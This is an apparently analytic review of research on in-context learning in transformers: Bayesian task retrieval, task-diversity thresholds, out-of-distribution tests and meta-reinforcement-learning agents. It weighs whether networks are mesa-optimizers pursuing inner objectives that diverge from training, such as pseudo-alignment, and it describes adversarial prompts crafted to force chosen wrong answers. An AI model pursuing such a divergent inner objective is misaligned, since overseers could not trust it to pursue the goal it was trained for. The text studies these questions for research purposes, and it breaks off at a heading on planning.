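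Large language models seem more flexible. A language model can give either the mean or the median of 1, 2 and 9 when asked. Wentworth makes a similar point about people. He lists tasks from one person's job, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and moderating online debates, and infers that humans have a search process that can take on new targets. But a language model may have learned the mean and the median as separate calculations. And if language models work out the objective itself from the context, as nostalgebraist points out, the experiments with squared error can't explain how.

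A better test would keep the data the same and change only the loss. Researchers could train a transformer on prompts that begin with a number p and ask for the w that minimizes the sum of |y − w|ᵖ over the targets y. For the targets 1, 2 and 9, the answer is 2 when p is 1 and 4 when p is 2. If training included only these two values of p, nothing would lead a network with two separate procedures to answer correctly for p = 1.5, where the best w is about 3.03. Even a network with a general procedure might fail, because two values are little evidence of what p means, so the training prompts should include many values of p and leave out a range for testing. None of the studies of function classes or algorithm selection described here varied the loss in this way, and none edited a trained network's error signal to see whether the rest of its procedure would optimize for a new objective.

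## In-context learning as Bayesian inference or task retrieval

A transformer that switches between least squares and logistic regression may just be recognizing which kind of data its prompt contains. Some researchers explain in-context learning in general this way: the examples in a prompt are evidence about which task the model faces, and the model answers by drawing on tasks it learned in training. If this fully explains in-context learning, reading a prompt needn't involve any optimization, and in-context learning gives little reason to think the model is a mesa-optimizer.

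### The prompt as evidence

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the idea of in-context learning as Bayesian inference to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their example is a prompt containing "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Short biographies typically go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model trained on them has to infer the kind of document before it can predict the next word. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property the document's latent concept, and argue that a model can use the same ability to infer what the examples in a prompt have in common.

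In their account, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The second factor is the posterior, the probability of each concept after the model has seen the prompt. Suppose the only concepts are nationalities and occupations, both are equally likely at first, and each example is four times as probable under nationalities. The odds for nationalities are then 4 to 1 after one example and 64 to 1 after three. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.9 under nationalities and 0.1 under occupations, its overall probability rises from 0.5 with no examples to 0.74 after one and 0.89 after three.

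Real prompts are more complicated because they contain unusual jumps between examples. In a biography, "German" rarely comes right before "Mahatma Gandhi". Such a jump is improbable under every concept, but it may be less improbable under the wrong one. If each jump favors occupations by a factor of 2, every example still doubles the odds of nationalities, but if it favors them by a factor of 5, each example lowers those odds. Xie and colleagues' main theorem is a general version of this result, in which predictions become optimal as the number of examples grows if each example carries enough information about the right concept to outweigh the misleading effect of the jumps.

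Xie and colleagues tested their Bayesian theory of in-context learning on a small artificial language with five concepts. Transformers trained on it became more accurate when the prompt contained more examples or longer ones. When the training text contained only one concept, extra examples didn't help, and when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training, in-context learning failed. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, did better than transformers. LSTMs have no attention layers, so they can't have been using the gradient step that von Oswald and colleagues built from attention.

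The order of the examples also mattered, and accuracy differed by 10–40% between orderings of the same four examples. Shen and colleagues used this kind of sensitivity as evidence against gradient descent in LLaMA-7B. It would also be evidence against a Bayesian learner that treated the examples as independent, since its posterior would be the same in any order. In Xie and colleagues' setting, however, the jumps between examples affect the probabilities, so the order can affect a Bayesian learner too.

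Xie and colleagues assume that the model has fit its training distribution exactly, then calculate what that distribution implies about prompts. They don't specify a mechanism, and describe learning as a natural result of Bayesian inference "without an explicit inference algorithm". Their theory could therefore be right about a model's predictions whether the model looks up tasks, runs gradient descent or does something else.

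### Ridge regression as a posterior mean

For linear regression, the Bayesian account and the optimization account can give exactly the same answer. Suppose the slopes in the training prompts come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which serves as the prior, and the targets contain Gaussian noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a slope w is proportional to the prior times the probability of the observed targets:

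exp(−w²/2) × exp(−Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)²/2σ²)

The most probable slope is the one that makes this product largest. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −2σ² turns the problem into finding the smallest value of

Σ(yᵢ − wxᵢ)² + σ²w²

This is the same ridge objective as before. Because the posterior is also Gaussian, its peak is at its mean, which is the best estimate under squared error. In the earlier example with a noise variance of 0.25, the posterior is centered on the ridge slope of 1.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.22.

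Von Oswald and colleagues make this connection themselves, writing that the algorithm in their networks can be "precisely cast as maximum a posteriori inference", which means choosing the most probable parameters given the data and the prior. The match is slightly less exact than that in their experiments, because they generated sequences with random orthogonal matrices, which never change a vector's length, and a Gaussian prior does not impose this restriction.

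A network could get 1.90 from the formula 10/5.25 or by improving a guess with gradient descent on the penalized error. It could also take slopes at intervals of 0.1, weight each by its posterior probability, and average them. All three procedures give the Bayesian answer, but only gradient descent matches the claim of von Oswald and colleagues. The optimization account specifies how the network calculates the answer that the Bayesian account specifies, so in this case they don't compete.

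### A learner that knows only two slopes

The accounts make different predictions when training contains only a few tasks. Suppose every training prompt has a slope of either 1 or 3, with equal probability, and the noise variance is 1. A Bayesian learner whose prior is this training distribution can only estimate a weighted average of 1 and 3. If it receives a prompt with a slope of 5, such as (1, 5), (2, 10) and further copies of both pairs, its estimate quickly approaches 3. The estimate from ridge regression with a penalty of 1 keeps moving toward 5.

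| Examples seen | Learner with slopes 1 and 3 | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.995 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.17 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 4.90 |

The narrow prior is an advantage when the task is one of the two it includes, because identifying one of a few known tasks takes little data. After the single example (1, 3), the learner with two slopes estimates a slope of 2.76, while ridge regression estimates 1.5. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes a bound on the error for models of this kind that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tasks, so going from 64 tasks to 4,096 doubles the bound.

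Both learners are Bayesian and differ only in their priors. One has a prior over the tasks that occurred in training, and the other has a prior over all slopes. The term "Bayesian" is therefore too broad to settle anything about mesa-optimization. If a researcher can choose the prior after seeing how a network behaves, the Bayesian account can fit both outcomes in the table. The account is useful when it fixes the prior in advance as the training distribution, because experiments can then test it.

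The experiments on mesa-optimization described so far couldn't test whether in-context learning is task retrieval. Von Oswald and colleagues deliberately drew a new matrix for every sequence, and pointed out that this prevents a network from reaching the lowest possible loss by memorizing.

### The number of training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks. They drew a fixed set of M coefficient lists before training and generated every training prompt from these. The inputs had eight dimensions, each prompt contained up to 16 examples, and the noise variance was 0.25. They then tested each transformer on the M training tasks and on new ones.

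For any M, the lowest possible training loss belongs to a learner like the one that knows only slopes 1 and 3. Its estimate is a weighted average of the stored coefficient lists w⁽¹⁾ to w⁽ᴹ⁾, and the weight of list i is proportional to

exp(−Σ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers performed much like this learner, doing well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more training tasks, their performance became less like this learner's and more like that of ridge regression. With enough, they did about as well as ridge regression on tasks they had never seen.

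Raventós and colleagues looked for the point where the change happens by giving the networks more training prompts for the same set of tasks. This extra repetition should make a network rely more on the stored tasks, and below roughly 16,000 tasks it did. Above roughly 33,000, it moved the network's predictions even closer to those of ridge regression. In a smaller transformer, the change happened between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks.

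Too little exposure to each task doesn't seem to explain the behavior of networks above the threshold. With 33,000 tasks, each task appeared in nearly 4,000 training prompts, and when Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller network for four times as long, its threshold stayed where it was. They also tested whether the network had memorized the tasks imprecisely, which might help with new tasks. They replaced each stored task with a cloud of similar ones and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than this blurred list. These finite runs can't exclude a very slow return to the stored tasks, but they are good evidence of a real change in the learned procedure.

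The result weakens one of the arguments against a separate mesa-objective. The argument was that anyone who knew the training loss and the training data could work out what the network minimizes on its prompt. Here the weighted list gives a lower training loss at every M, but the networks above the threshold learned something else with a slightly higher loss. So the inner procedure also depends on which solutions training tends to find.

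The threshold also fits the 2019 argument that varied tasks favor a model that solves problems as they come over one that stores solutions. Making the smaller network wider or deeper raised its threshold, as expected if the added size let it store more tasks, but widening the base network didn't change its threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered the threshold. Quadrupling the number of input dimensions raised the threshold only about fourfold, even though the number of tasks needed to cover the task space grows exponentially with dimension.

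Raventós and colleagues call the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian, meaning that it isn't Bayesian with respect to the training tasks. Ridge regression is still Bayesian for a Gaussian prior. The researchers compared predictions without looking inside the networks, so their study shows when transformers learn procedures that work on new tasks, but not whether those procedures involve a search.

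### Strategies that compete during training

The same division between stored and new tasks appears outside regression. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from ten-state Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each training sequence came from one chain in a set of between 4 and 2,048.

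Park and colleagues could describe the networks' predictions almost perfectly as a mixture of four strategies. Two are retrieval strategies, which compare the sequence with the training chains and average the chains that fit best. The other two estimate probabilities from the sequence alone. Within each pair, one strategy uses only how often each state occurs, and the other uses how often one state follows another. For example, if state A has occurred five times and B came next three times, the strategy that estimates transitions puts the probability that B follows A at (1 + 3)/(10 + 5), or about 0.27. The added 1 and 10 come from a prior that treats all ten states alike. They note that all four strategies are forms of Bayesian inference.

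Networks trained on few chains did well only on those chains. With more than 64 training chains, they did nearly as well on new chains as on old ones. But they could lose this ability as training continued. With 128 training chains, the error on new chains dropped sharply after about 600 training steps and then began to rise, because the network was returning to retrieval. Park and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that general claims about it may not be possible.

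In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used the same kind of task and traced the circuits behind these strategies. The network estimates transitions with an induction head, a pair of attention layers. The first layer records at each position the state before it. The second finds earlier positions where that record matches the current state and averages the states found there.

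Retrieval uses a different circuit, which the paper calls a task recognition head. The network turns each pair of neighboring states into a vector and averages these vectors over the whole sequence. This average is the task vector, a compact representation of the chain that probably produced the sequence. The second MLP then combines the task vector with the current state to predict the next one. When the researchers inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence while the network was reading a sequence from another chain, the network predicted according to the first chain. Probes also suggested that the task vectors represent the posterior over training chains, not the transition frequencies themselves.

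Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of training chains. Below about 94, the networks only memorized the chains. Between about 94 and 7,000, they learned to handle new chains but went back to memorizing if training continued. Above about 7,000, a value the researchers estimated by extrapolation, the networks should keep the general strategy.

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. It roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorization by giving the network the identity of the chain. The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity, especially on how many different chains the second MLP can decode from a task vector.

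Wurgaft and colleagues argue that in-context learning strategies emerge rationally (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). At the lower threshold of 94 chains, such an explanation can't fully predict from the data alone which strategy a network will learn. Networks trained on the same distribution of tasks but with different random seeds ended up with different strategies. Some quickly learned to handle new chains, and others never did.

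These studies complicate the picture from regression because they suggest that the ability to learn new tasks from a prompt isn't enough to show that a network optimizes. The general strategy for Markov chains works on tasks the network has never seen, but it only involves counting transitions. Although the resulting frequencies minimize a loss on the sequence, just as an average minimizes squared distances, the circuit doesn't use that loss.

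Counting works here because there are only ten states, so the current state has usually occurred before. In the dynamical systems that von Oswald and colleagues studied, states are lists of real numbers and never repeat exactly. An induction head can still average what followed the most similar past states. In their comparison, however, this method got worse as the number of dimensions grew, while regularized least squares was hardly affected. The case for optimization is therefore stronger in problems with many continuous dimensions.

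### Retrieval in language models

Researchers can't list the tasks in a language model's training data, so the evidence that language models retrieve tasks is less direct. In the best-known result, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in prompts for classification and multiple-choice tasks with random ones, and this often reduced performance only modestly, according to the summary in *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026). A procedure that fits a model to the examples should learn nothing useful from random labels. If a language model still classifies film reviews correctly after such a prompt, it must have learned to tell good reviews from bad ones during training. The examples then mainly show the possible labels and the answer format.

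Xie and colleagues' theory can accommodate Min and colleagues' 2022 result, because it also treats the inputs as evidence about the task. A series of film reviews suggests sentiment classification even if the labels are wrong. The experiment is much less informative about tasks that a model can't know in advance, such as assigning meaningless labels by an arbitrary rule, because the model can learn the rule only from correct labels. Raventós and colleagues mention later work by Wei and colleagues on how familiar meanings and the labels in the prompt each influence the answers, and how this varies with model size. Min and colleagues' result therefore shouldn't be read as a fixed property of language models.

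Studies of activations have found compact representations of tasks. Hendel, Geva and Globerson reported in 2023 that in-context learning creates task vectors in language models. Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads carry such representations, which they call function vectors, across a range of tasks. Yin and Steinhardt later compared these heads with induction heads in several language models. According to a summary by Rød and colleagues, in-context learning in the larger models depended mainly on the function-vector heads, and induction heads may be an earlier stage in training that helps function-vector heads develop.

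This evidence favors recognition over copying from earlier in the prompt, but it less clearly favors recognition over optimization. A network that fits a slope to its examples also ends up with a compact representation of the task, the slope itself. So finding a vector that makes a model carry out a task shows that the model represents the solution, but not how the model arrived at it.

Gibson and colleagues found that in a simplified version of their task recognition head, the same circuit could retrieve stored chains or generalize to new ones. With enough training chains and a large enough task vector, it read the transition statistics from the vector and handled new chains almost optimally, without an induction head. This is a reason for caution in interpreting task vectors in language models, which could likewise stand for a task from training or for one the model has just worked out.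 Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had yet found the circuit that produces such representations in language models.

Other researchers have extended the Bayesian account to large models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a language model's output as the result of inference over latent concepts. It aims to give a single explanation of in-context learning and activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behavior by altering its activations. Like the theory of Xie and colleagues, it describes how evidence should change a model's answers, but several different mechanisms could produce those changes.

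### Whether retrieval is a search

Retrieval resembles optimization in Raventós and colleagues' formula. A program that calculated the weights would compute the squared error of every stored task on the examples and give the tasks with the lowest error the most influence. This procedure meets even the strictest reading of "explicitly represented", which gradient descent does not. If a network actually worked through the list of tasks this way, we could reasonably call the process an exhaustive search.

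But image classifiers also compute a score for every label and choose the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues don't regard most of them as searching. The task recognition head is built much like a classifier. The log-probability of a sequence under a given chain is a sum with one term per transition, so averaging over pairs of states can in principle produce the evidence for all the stored chains at once. Nothing in the circuit proposes a candidate, finds that it fits badly and moves on to a better one. By the standard that Hubinger and colleagues apply to classifiers, this is recognition and not search, even though its output is close to the Bayesian average. (Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a related argument about agents that learn from rewards, which he describes as conditioning on their observations.)

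The mesa-optimization claim therefore covers only the part of in-context learning in which the prompt supplies a rule that training didn't, and the network finds that rule by improving a candidate over several layers. Small transformers trained on varied regression problems are still good examples, because the evidence for their gradient-based procedure comes from their weights and activations as well as their predictions. The claim doesn't cover prompts that identify a task the model already knows, which probably include the quiz about capitals and many of the classification tasks researchers have used to test language models. It also doesn't cover new tasks that a network can solve by counting or with a closed formula.

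Nobody has established how much of the in-context learning in language models is something other than task recognition. The models certainly receive prompts whose rule isn't in their training data, and the Llama model that learned from rewards in simple games needed something like an error signal to do so. But the random-label results and the function-vector heads suggest that recognition explains much of the performance on familiar tasks. Most of the usual tests consist of such tasks, so a high score on them is poor evidence of an inner optimizer.

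## What in-context learners do outside their training distribution

Prompts unlike any in training are a better test for an inner optimizer than familiar tasks, because they can separate a network's objective from its abilities, as Hubinger's maze test does. In regression, a network with its own objective should keep minimizing it competently on new inputs, even where this leads to bad predictions. If the network has instead reached the limit of its abilities, its predictions should become erratic or drift toward a default such as 0.

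Wrong predictions alone can't settle whether a network is minimizing an alternative objective, since any set of predictions minimizes some function. Researchers have to name the objective before they look at the results. If the network is minimizing it, the predictions should come close to its minimum, and closer with more examples or layers. A network might instead minimize the ordinary squared error on its examples, but with an algorithm that works well only on inputs like those in training. In that case its errors should grow with the distance from the training data, and larger networks should make smaller errors.

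### Regression prompts for a sequence model

Von Oswald and colleagues came closest to showing a distinct objective when they gave regression prompts to transformers trained on dynamical systems. A network that pairs every item with the next also fits false pairs, so it would answer 3.12 instead of 6 to the earlier prompt 1, 2, 2, 4, 3.

In the experiment, the inputs were random vectors, and the targets were those vectors multiplied by a random matrix that preserves length. On a long prompt of this kind, a procedure that fits all neighboring pairs should produce coefficients that approach half their correct values. Almost half of the pairs are false ones, which link a target to the next input. Because that input is unrelated to the target, the products from the false pairs cancel out on average, but these pairs still double the sum of squares that least squares divides by. More examples don't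 correct this, and the squared error levels off at a quarter of what a network would get by always answering 0.

The false pairs can also make a short prompt worse than no prompt. Suppose the prompt begins 1, 2, −2, so the next item should be −4. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, −2) give a slope of −0.4 and a prediction of 0.8, which misses by 4.8, while an answer of 0 would miss by only 4. This would explain the early rise in error that the networks shared with least squares on the wrongly paired data. Large language models sometimes show a similar rise, which researchers call early ascent. Von Oswald and colleagues say they have identified one cause of it but don't claim it is the only one.

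Tuning a separator token improved the predictions, and tuning a second token at the start of the prompt seemed to help further with the first few examples. One or two tokens are unlikely to have taught the network regression from scratch. The network evidently already had a usable fitting procedure but had been applying it to the wrong pairs.

This rules out a simple breakdown, but two readings remain. One is that the case is a harmless pseudo-alignment. Fitting every pair of neighbors predicted the next item very well in training, and the network keeps doing it where it no longer does. Von Oswald and colleagues stress that both the data and the loss differed from those in training, but the change of loss makes little difference here. The original loss also counts errors on the targets, and adds only the errors on the inputs, for which no prediction is better on average than 0. A network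 that minimized the original loss on these prompts would still answer 6, which weakens the objection that the training loss never covered regression and so gave the network nothing to diverge from.

On the other reading, the network has the right objective but the wrong model of the data. A statistician who mistook the prompt for a time series would make the same errors, but they wouldn't show that she wanted to fit false pairs. More data wouldn't fix her errors either, unless she considered a different kind of model.

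Hubinger's test can't distinguish these readings, because under either one the learner would competently fit the false pairs. The 2019 definition slightly favors pseudo-alignment, since it identifies the objective with the criterion the search uses, and the false pairs are part of that criterion. The same issue came up with the ridge penalty, which we could also describe as either an assumption or part of a goal. In both cases the only consequence is a less accurate prediction.

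The evidence for competent fitting is also incomplete. The researchers compared average errors, and two procedures can have similar average errors while giving different answers to the same prompt.

### Noisy targets

Garg and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the 12-layer transformer they had trained on linear functions of 20 inputs. Its training targets had no noise, so least squares without a penalty was the best possible method in training. When the researchers added noise with a variance of 1 to the targets, ridge regression worked better.

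The difference between least squares and ridge regression is largest when there are about as many examples as unknown coefficients. Suppose the one unknown slope is 2 and the only example has an input of 0.1. Noise of 1 raises the target from 0.2 to 1.2. Least squares fits this example exactly, with a slope of 12. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 gives a slope of about 0.12, which is also wrong but much closer to 2. With 20 unknown coefficients, the error of least squares on noisy data likewise peaks near 20 examples and then falls.

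The transformer's error also had this peak, and at other prompt lengths it closely followed the error of least squares. So the network reproduced a characteristic mistake of the objective that had been best in training. This is evidence for a different objective in the same limited sense that an outdated ridge penalty is. But the match was weakest near 20 examples, where the penalty matters most.

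### Larger, smaller and skewed inputs

Garg and colleagues also changed the scale of the prompts by multiplying either the linear function's coefficients or the inputs by a constant, and measured the error after 40 examples. Exact least squares would have an error of 0 at every scale.

| Factor | Error with scaled coefficients | Error with scaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
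| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

A gradient step with a fixed step size would show a similar asymmetry. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the first step takes the slope from 0 to 1, halfway to the correct value. If the correct slope is three times as large, the examples are (1, 6) and (2, 12), and the first step takes the slope to 3, again halfway. If the inputs are three times as large instead, the examples are (3, 6) and (6, 12). The correct slope is still 2, but the first step takes the slope to 9.

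The table is evidence against an exact closed-form solution, because a network that divides by the spread of its inputs, as in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, should in principle find the right slope at any scale. It doesn't show that the transformer uses gradient descent, since other algorithms with settings tuned to the usual size of the inputs would have the same weakness. Most plausibly, Garg and colleagues' network has the same objective as least squares but uses a different algorithm, which fails at the extremes.

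Their other tests mostly support this:

- When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the network matched least squares up to 10 examples, and then its error stopped falling.

- When all the inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace, the error was 0.0014 after 20 examples, so the network could handle inputs that were linearly dependent on one another.

- When the signs of the inputs were the same in every example but usually different in the query, the error after 40 examples was 0.004. That is about seven times the normal error but far below that of a method that looks up the nearest examples.

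- When the query was at right angles to every example, so that the prompt contained no information about it, the network answered close to 0, which is the best answer available.

Larger networks made considerably smaller errors on most of the shifted prompts, even when they were hardly more accurate on normal ones. We would expect this if the errors came from approximating least squares imperfectly. If the networks were accurately minimizing some other objective, we would not expect larger ones to come closer to least squares.

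For a single layer of linear self-attention, the sensitivity to inputs has a mathematical explanation, which Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) give in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. They prove that training from a suitable starting point leads to a layer that answers a query x with

xᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ yᵢxᵢ

where M is the number of examples in the prompt and Γ is a matrix stored in the weights. If the training prompts are long, Γ is close to the covariance matrix of the training inputs. With one-dimensional inputs, this means the layer takes the average product of inputs and targets and divides it by the average squared input in training. Least squares would divide by the average squared input in the current prompt.

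Suppose the training inputs have a variance of 1, and a new prompt has a slope of 2 and inputs with a variance of 4. The average product of input and output is then about 8, so the layer's slope is about 8 instead of 2. More examples don't correct this error, because they bring the layer's slope closer to 8.

By the same formula, slopes of an unusual size and noisy targets are harmless, because neither affects Γ and the noise averages out with enough examples. The layer also handles targets that don't lie on a line. If the inputs have a standard normal distribution and each target is the cube of its input, the average product of input and target is 3, so the layer's slope approaches 3. This is the slope of the best line through the origin for these data.

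This last result looks like the competent pursuit of an objective, because the layer finds the best linear fit to data for which a curve would predict better. But it is more natural to regard the slope of 8 as the failure of an algorithm on inputs it wasn't tuned for, since the layer takes only one step and doesn't search for a minimum. We can write down a function that has its minimum at 8, ½w² − 8w, and when the inputs have a variance of 1 it equals half the mean squared error, apart from a constant, but we would be choosing this function after seeing the answer.

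Γ also depends on the length of the training prompts. With one-dimensional inputs of variance 1 and ten examples per training prompt, Γ equals 1.2, so the layer's slope is about 17% too small no matter how many examples a later prompt contains.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a single linear layer remains unreliable even when the input distribution varies from prompt to prompt in training. Large nonlinear transformers performed better on new input distributions, especially after varied training. It therefore seems that a network can learn to adjust to its inputs if it has enough layers or nonlinear parts.

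### Examples chosen to mislead

Random shifts may miss the prompts on which two algorithms differ most. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues deliberately searched for such prompts in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024). They altered a few examples in a prompt to make one learner give a particular wrong answer, then checked whether the same prompt produced the same wrong answer in another.

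This can tell algorithms apart. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3, and an attacker wants the answer 30. If the attacker changes the second target from 4 to 49, one gradient step from zero with a step size of 0.1 gives 30. The same change also badly misleads least squares, but it gives a slope of 20 and an answer of 60 instead of the 30 the attacker wanted.

Anwar and colleagues prove that changing a single example can make a one-layer linear transformer give any answer. When they applied the attacks from their proof to trained one-layer linear transformers, the models gave almost exactly the intended answers. Standard transformers with the GPT-2 architecture made large errors on the same prompts but didn't give the intended answers, whatever their depth. So these standard transformers don't perform a single gradient step when they do regression. This limits the original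 result proposed by von Oswald, who is one of Anwar's coauthors.

Prompts designed to mislead least squares had a similar effect on some of the transformers but not on others, and the transformers matched least squares less closely as the intended answer became more extreme. Prompts designed to mislead a transformer produced much larger differences between it and least squares. The transformers therefore seem to have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

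Anwar and colleagues also compared transformers that differed only in their random training seed. Among networks with three or six layers, prompts that misled one usually misled another in the same way. This was much less common among larger networks, although all of them were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts.

If two networks exactly minimized the same squared error on the examples, any prompt would affect both in the same way. At least one of the larger networks must therefore depart from that objective on these prompts. Different approximations to the same objective seem more likely than a different objective for each seed, because the attack searches for inputs on which an approximation is poor. I count the result as evidence that the networks use different algorithms. The authors are cautious even about this conclusion, because they compared only the networks' outputs, and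 the same algorithm with different settings might also explain the differences.

Training can reduce this weakness. When the researchers included prompts with three altered examples in training, the networks became much more resistant, even to prompts with seven altered examples. When the alterations were to the inputs, this training reduced accuracy on normal prompts very little. The networks were still trained on squared error, but they learned a procedure that, unlike ordinary least squares, gives less influence to suspicious examples.

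These results make it harder to generalize from simple models to standard ones. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) raises the same concern, noting that standard transformers differ in architecture from the models in most of the theory, and that a network able to express a precise algorithm may still not learn it from data.

### A task that changes partway through the prompt

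A prompt can also differ from the training data by switching tasks partway through. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs. Each training prompt contained only one kind of function. Each test prompt contained up to 20 examples of one kind, then up to 20 of the other, and ended with a query of the second kind.

Earlier examples interfered with later predictions. The more linear examples came first, the larger the error on the quadratic query. Further quadratic examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the one before. The same pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first.

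A learner that fits all the examples would also recover slowly from a change in the targets. Suppose every input is 1, the first ten targets are 1, and all later targets are 3. Least squares weights every example equally, so it predicts the average target: 1.33 after two new examples, 2 after ten, and 2.33 after twenty. The old examples still lower the prediction long after the change is obvious. Slow recovery is therefore compatible with competently optimizing a proxy, the fit to the whole prompt.

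But a shared objective of fitting all the examples can't be the whole explanation, because recovery also depended on the order of training. Networks trained on linear functions first and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest on quadratic queries. Those trained on linear functions and then on a mixture came next, and those trained on a random mixture from the start recovered least. The fastest group also did noticeably worse on linear queries, a failure that Rød and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting, in which later training damages an earlier ability.

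The Bayesian account also makes no clear prediction here. Once a prompt contains several exact examples of each kind, no function from training fits all of them, so every training task has a probability of zero. The network's response then depends on details of its learned procedure that training never tested. Rød and colleagues suggest comparing their results with closed-form regression in future work. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the interference comes from faithful fitting and how much from a failure to adapt.

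Von Oswald and colleagues had tried something similar, giving their sequence models two regression tasks in a row. The models learned the second task too, although their training had not prepared them for a change of task. The researchers had expected this of a procedure that keeps fitting a linear model to the incoming data.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The sequence models offer the best chance of a decisive test, because swapping the examples changes the false pairs but not the true ones. In the order 2, 4, 1, 2, 3, the neighboring pairs are (2, 4), (4, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The products of the pairs sum to 20 and the squares of their first numbers sum to 25, so the slope is 20/25, or 0.8.

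| What the network does | Answer to 1, 2, 2, 4, 3 | Answer to 2, 4, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fits all neighboring pairs | 3.12 | 2.4 |
| Fits only the true examples | 6 | 6 |
| Breaks down | No predictable value | No predictable value |

Researchers could calculate the expected change for thousands of reordered prompts in advance and compare it with the change in the network's answers. They should repeat the test with networks of different depths and random seeds. If the networks have the objective of fitting all neighboring pairs, deeper ones should come closer to the first row, and those with different seeds should agree. If the answers follow the first row only roughly, and different seeds deviate from it in different ways, the networks probably share an objective but approximate it with different algorithms. Answers unrelated to any calculated value would indicate a failure.

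A second step could help distinguish a wrong objective from a wrong model of the data. Researchers could keep the weights fixed and tune a token at the start of the prompt, as von Oswald and colleagues did, but only to improve the network's predictions of the next input. The best prediction there is 0, because each input is independent of the target before it. They would then measure the network's predictions of the targets, which the token was not tuned for. If the network stopped fitting the false pairs when predicting targets too, the pairs would look like a mistaken assumption that the token had corrected. If it predicted 0 for the inputs but still used the false pairs to predict the targets, that would favor the view that the pairs are part of its objective. This second outcome would be less conclusive, because the token might have changed only the network's output where it predicts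 inputs, not the fitting procedure.

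## Learned learners that act: in-context reinforcement learning

An agent's actions influence what it sees next, whereas a regression network's predictions have no effect on the examples it receives. The agent's performance also depends on what happens in its environment. If such an agent runs its own learning procedure, that procedure's objective could concern outcomes in the world, not just the fit of a line. In 2016, six years before the work on regression prompts, researchers built agents of this kind from recurrent networks, which carry activations forward from each step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues considered this work the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers.

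### Learning with frozen weights

The simplest task for such an agent is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers (arms) that pay out with different, unknown probabilities. The agent has to try both arms and then favor the better one, without wasting too many pulls on the worse.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave a recurrent network a new two-armed bandit in every episode, with 100 pulls per episode. Before each pull, the network received its previous action and the resulting reward as inputs. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm outside the network used the same rewards to adjust the network's weights over 20,000 episodes.

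The researchers then froze the weights and tested the network on new bandits. It still learned within each episode which arm to favor. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard bandit algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs, its performance fell to chance.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a similar design, in which the network's activations carried over between episodes of the same task. On bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned less than the Gittins approximation, 438.9 against 463.7. But the same kind of network did as well as the Gittins index when the researchers trained it to imitate that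 method, so the shortfall came from the training, not from a limit on what the network could compute.

Duan and colleagues also trained a network to find a target in small mazes using only a first-person view. Each maze stayed the same for two episodes. In new mazes, the average successful path took 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second. In mazes larger than any in training, the average fell from 180 steps to 152. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and explored again, and it didn't improve further over three more episodes.

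Hubinger has suggested that training produces such learners because the outer algorithm can use a reward only after the agent has acted. If acting well requires information from earlier in the episode, the network has to process that information itself. Another participant in the same online discussion objected that the outer algorithm could in principle update the weights after every step. In this participant's view, the reason is instead that weight updates are a poor way to keep track of recent events, whereas activations can change in whatever way the task requires.

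Neither explanation specifies the procedure inside the network, and the Bayesian account doesn't either. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), such a network approximates the best possible policy for its training tasks if it is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum, but many procedures could produce that policy.

### Behavior that looks like planning

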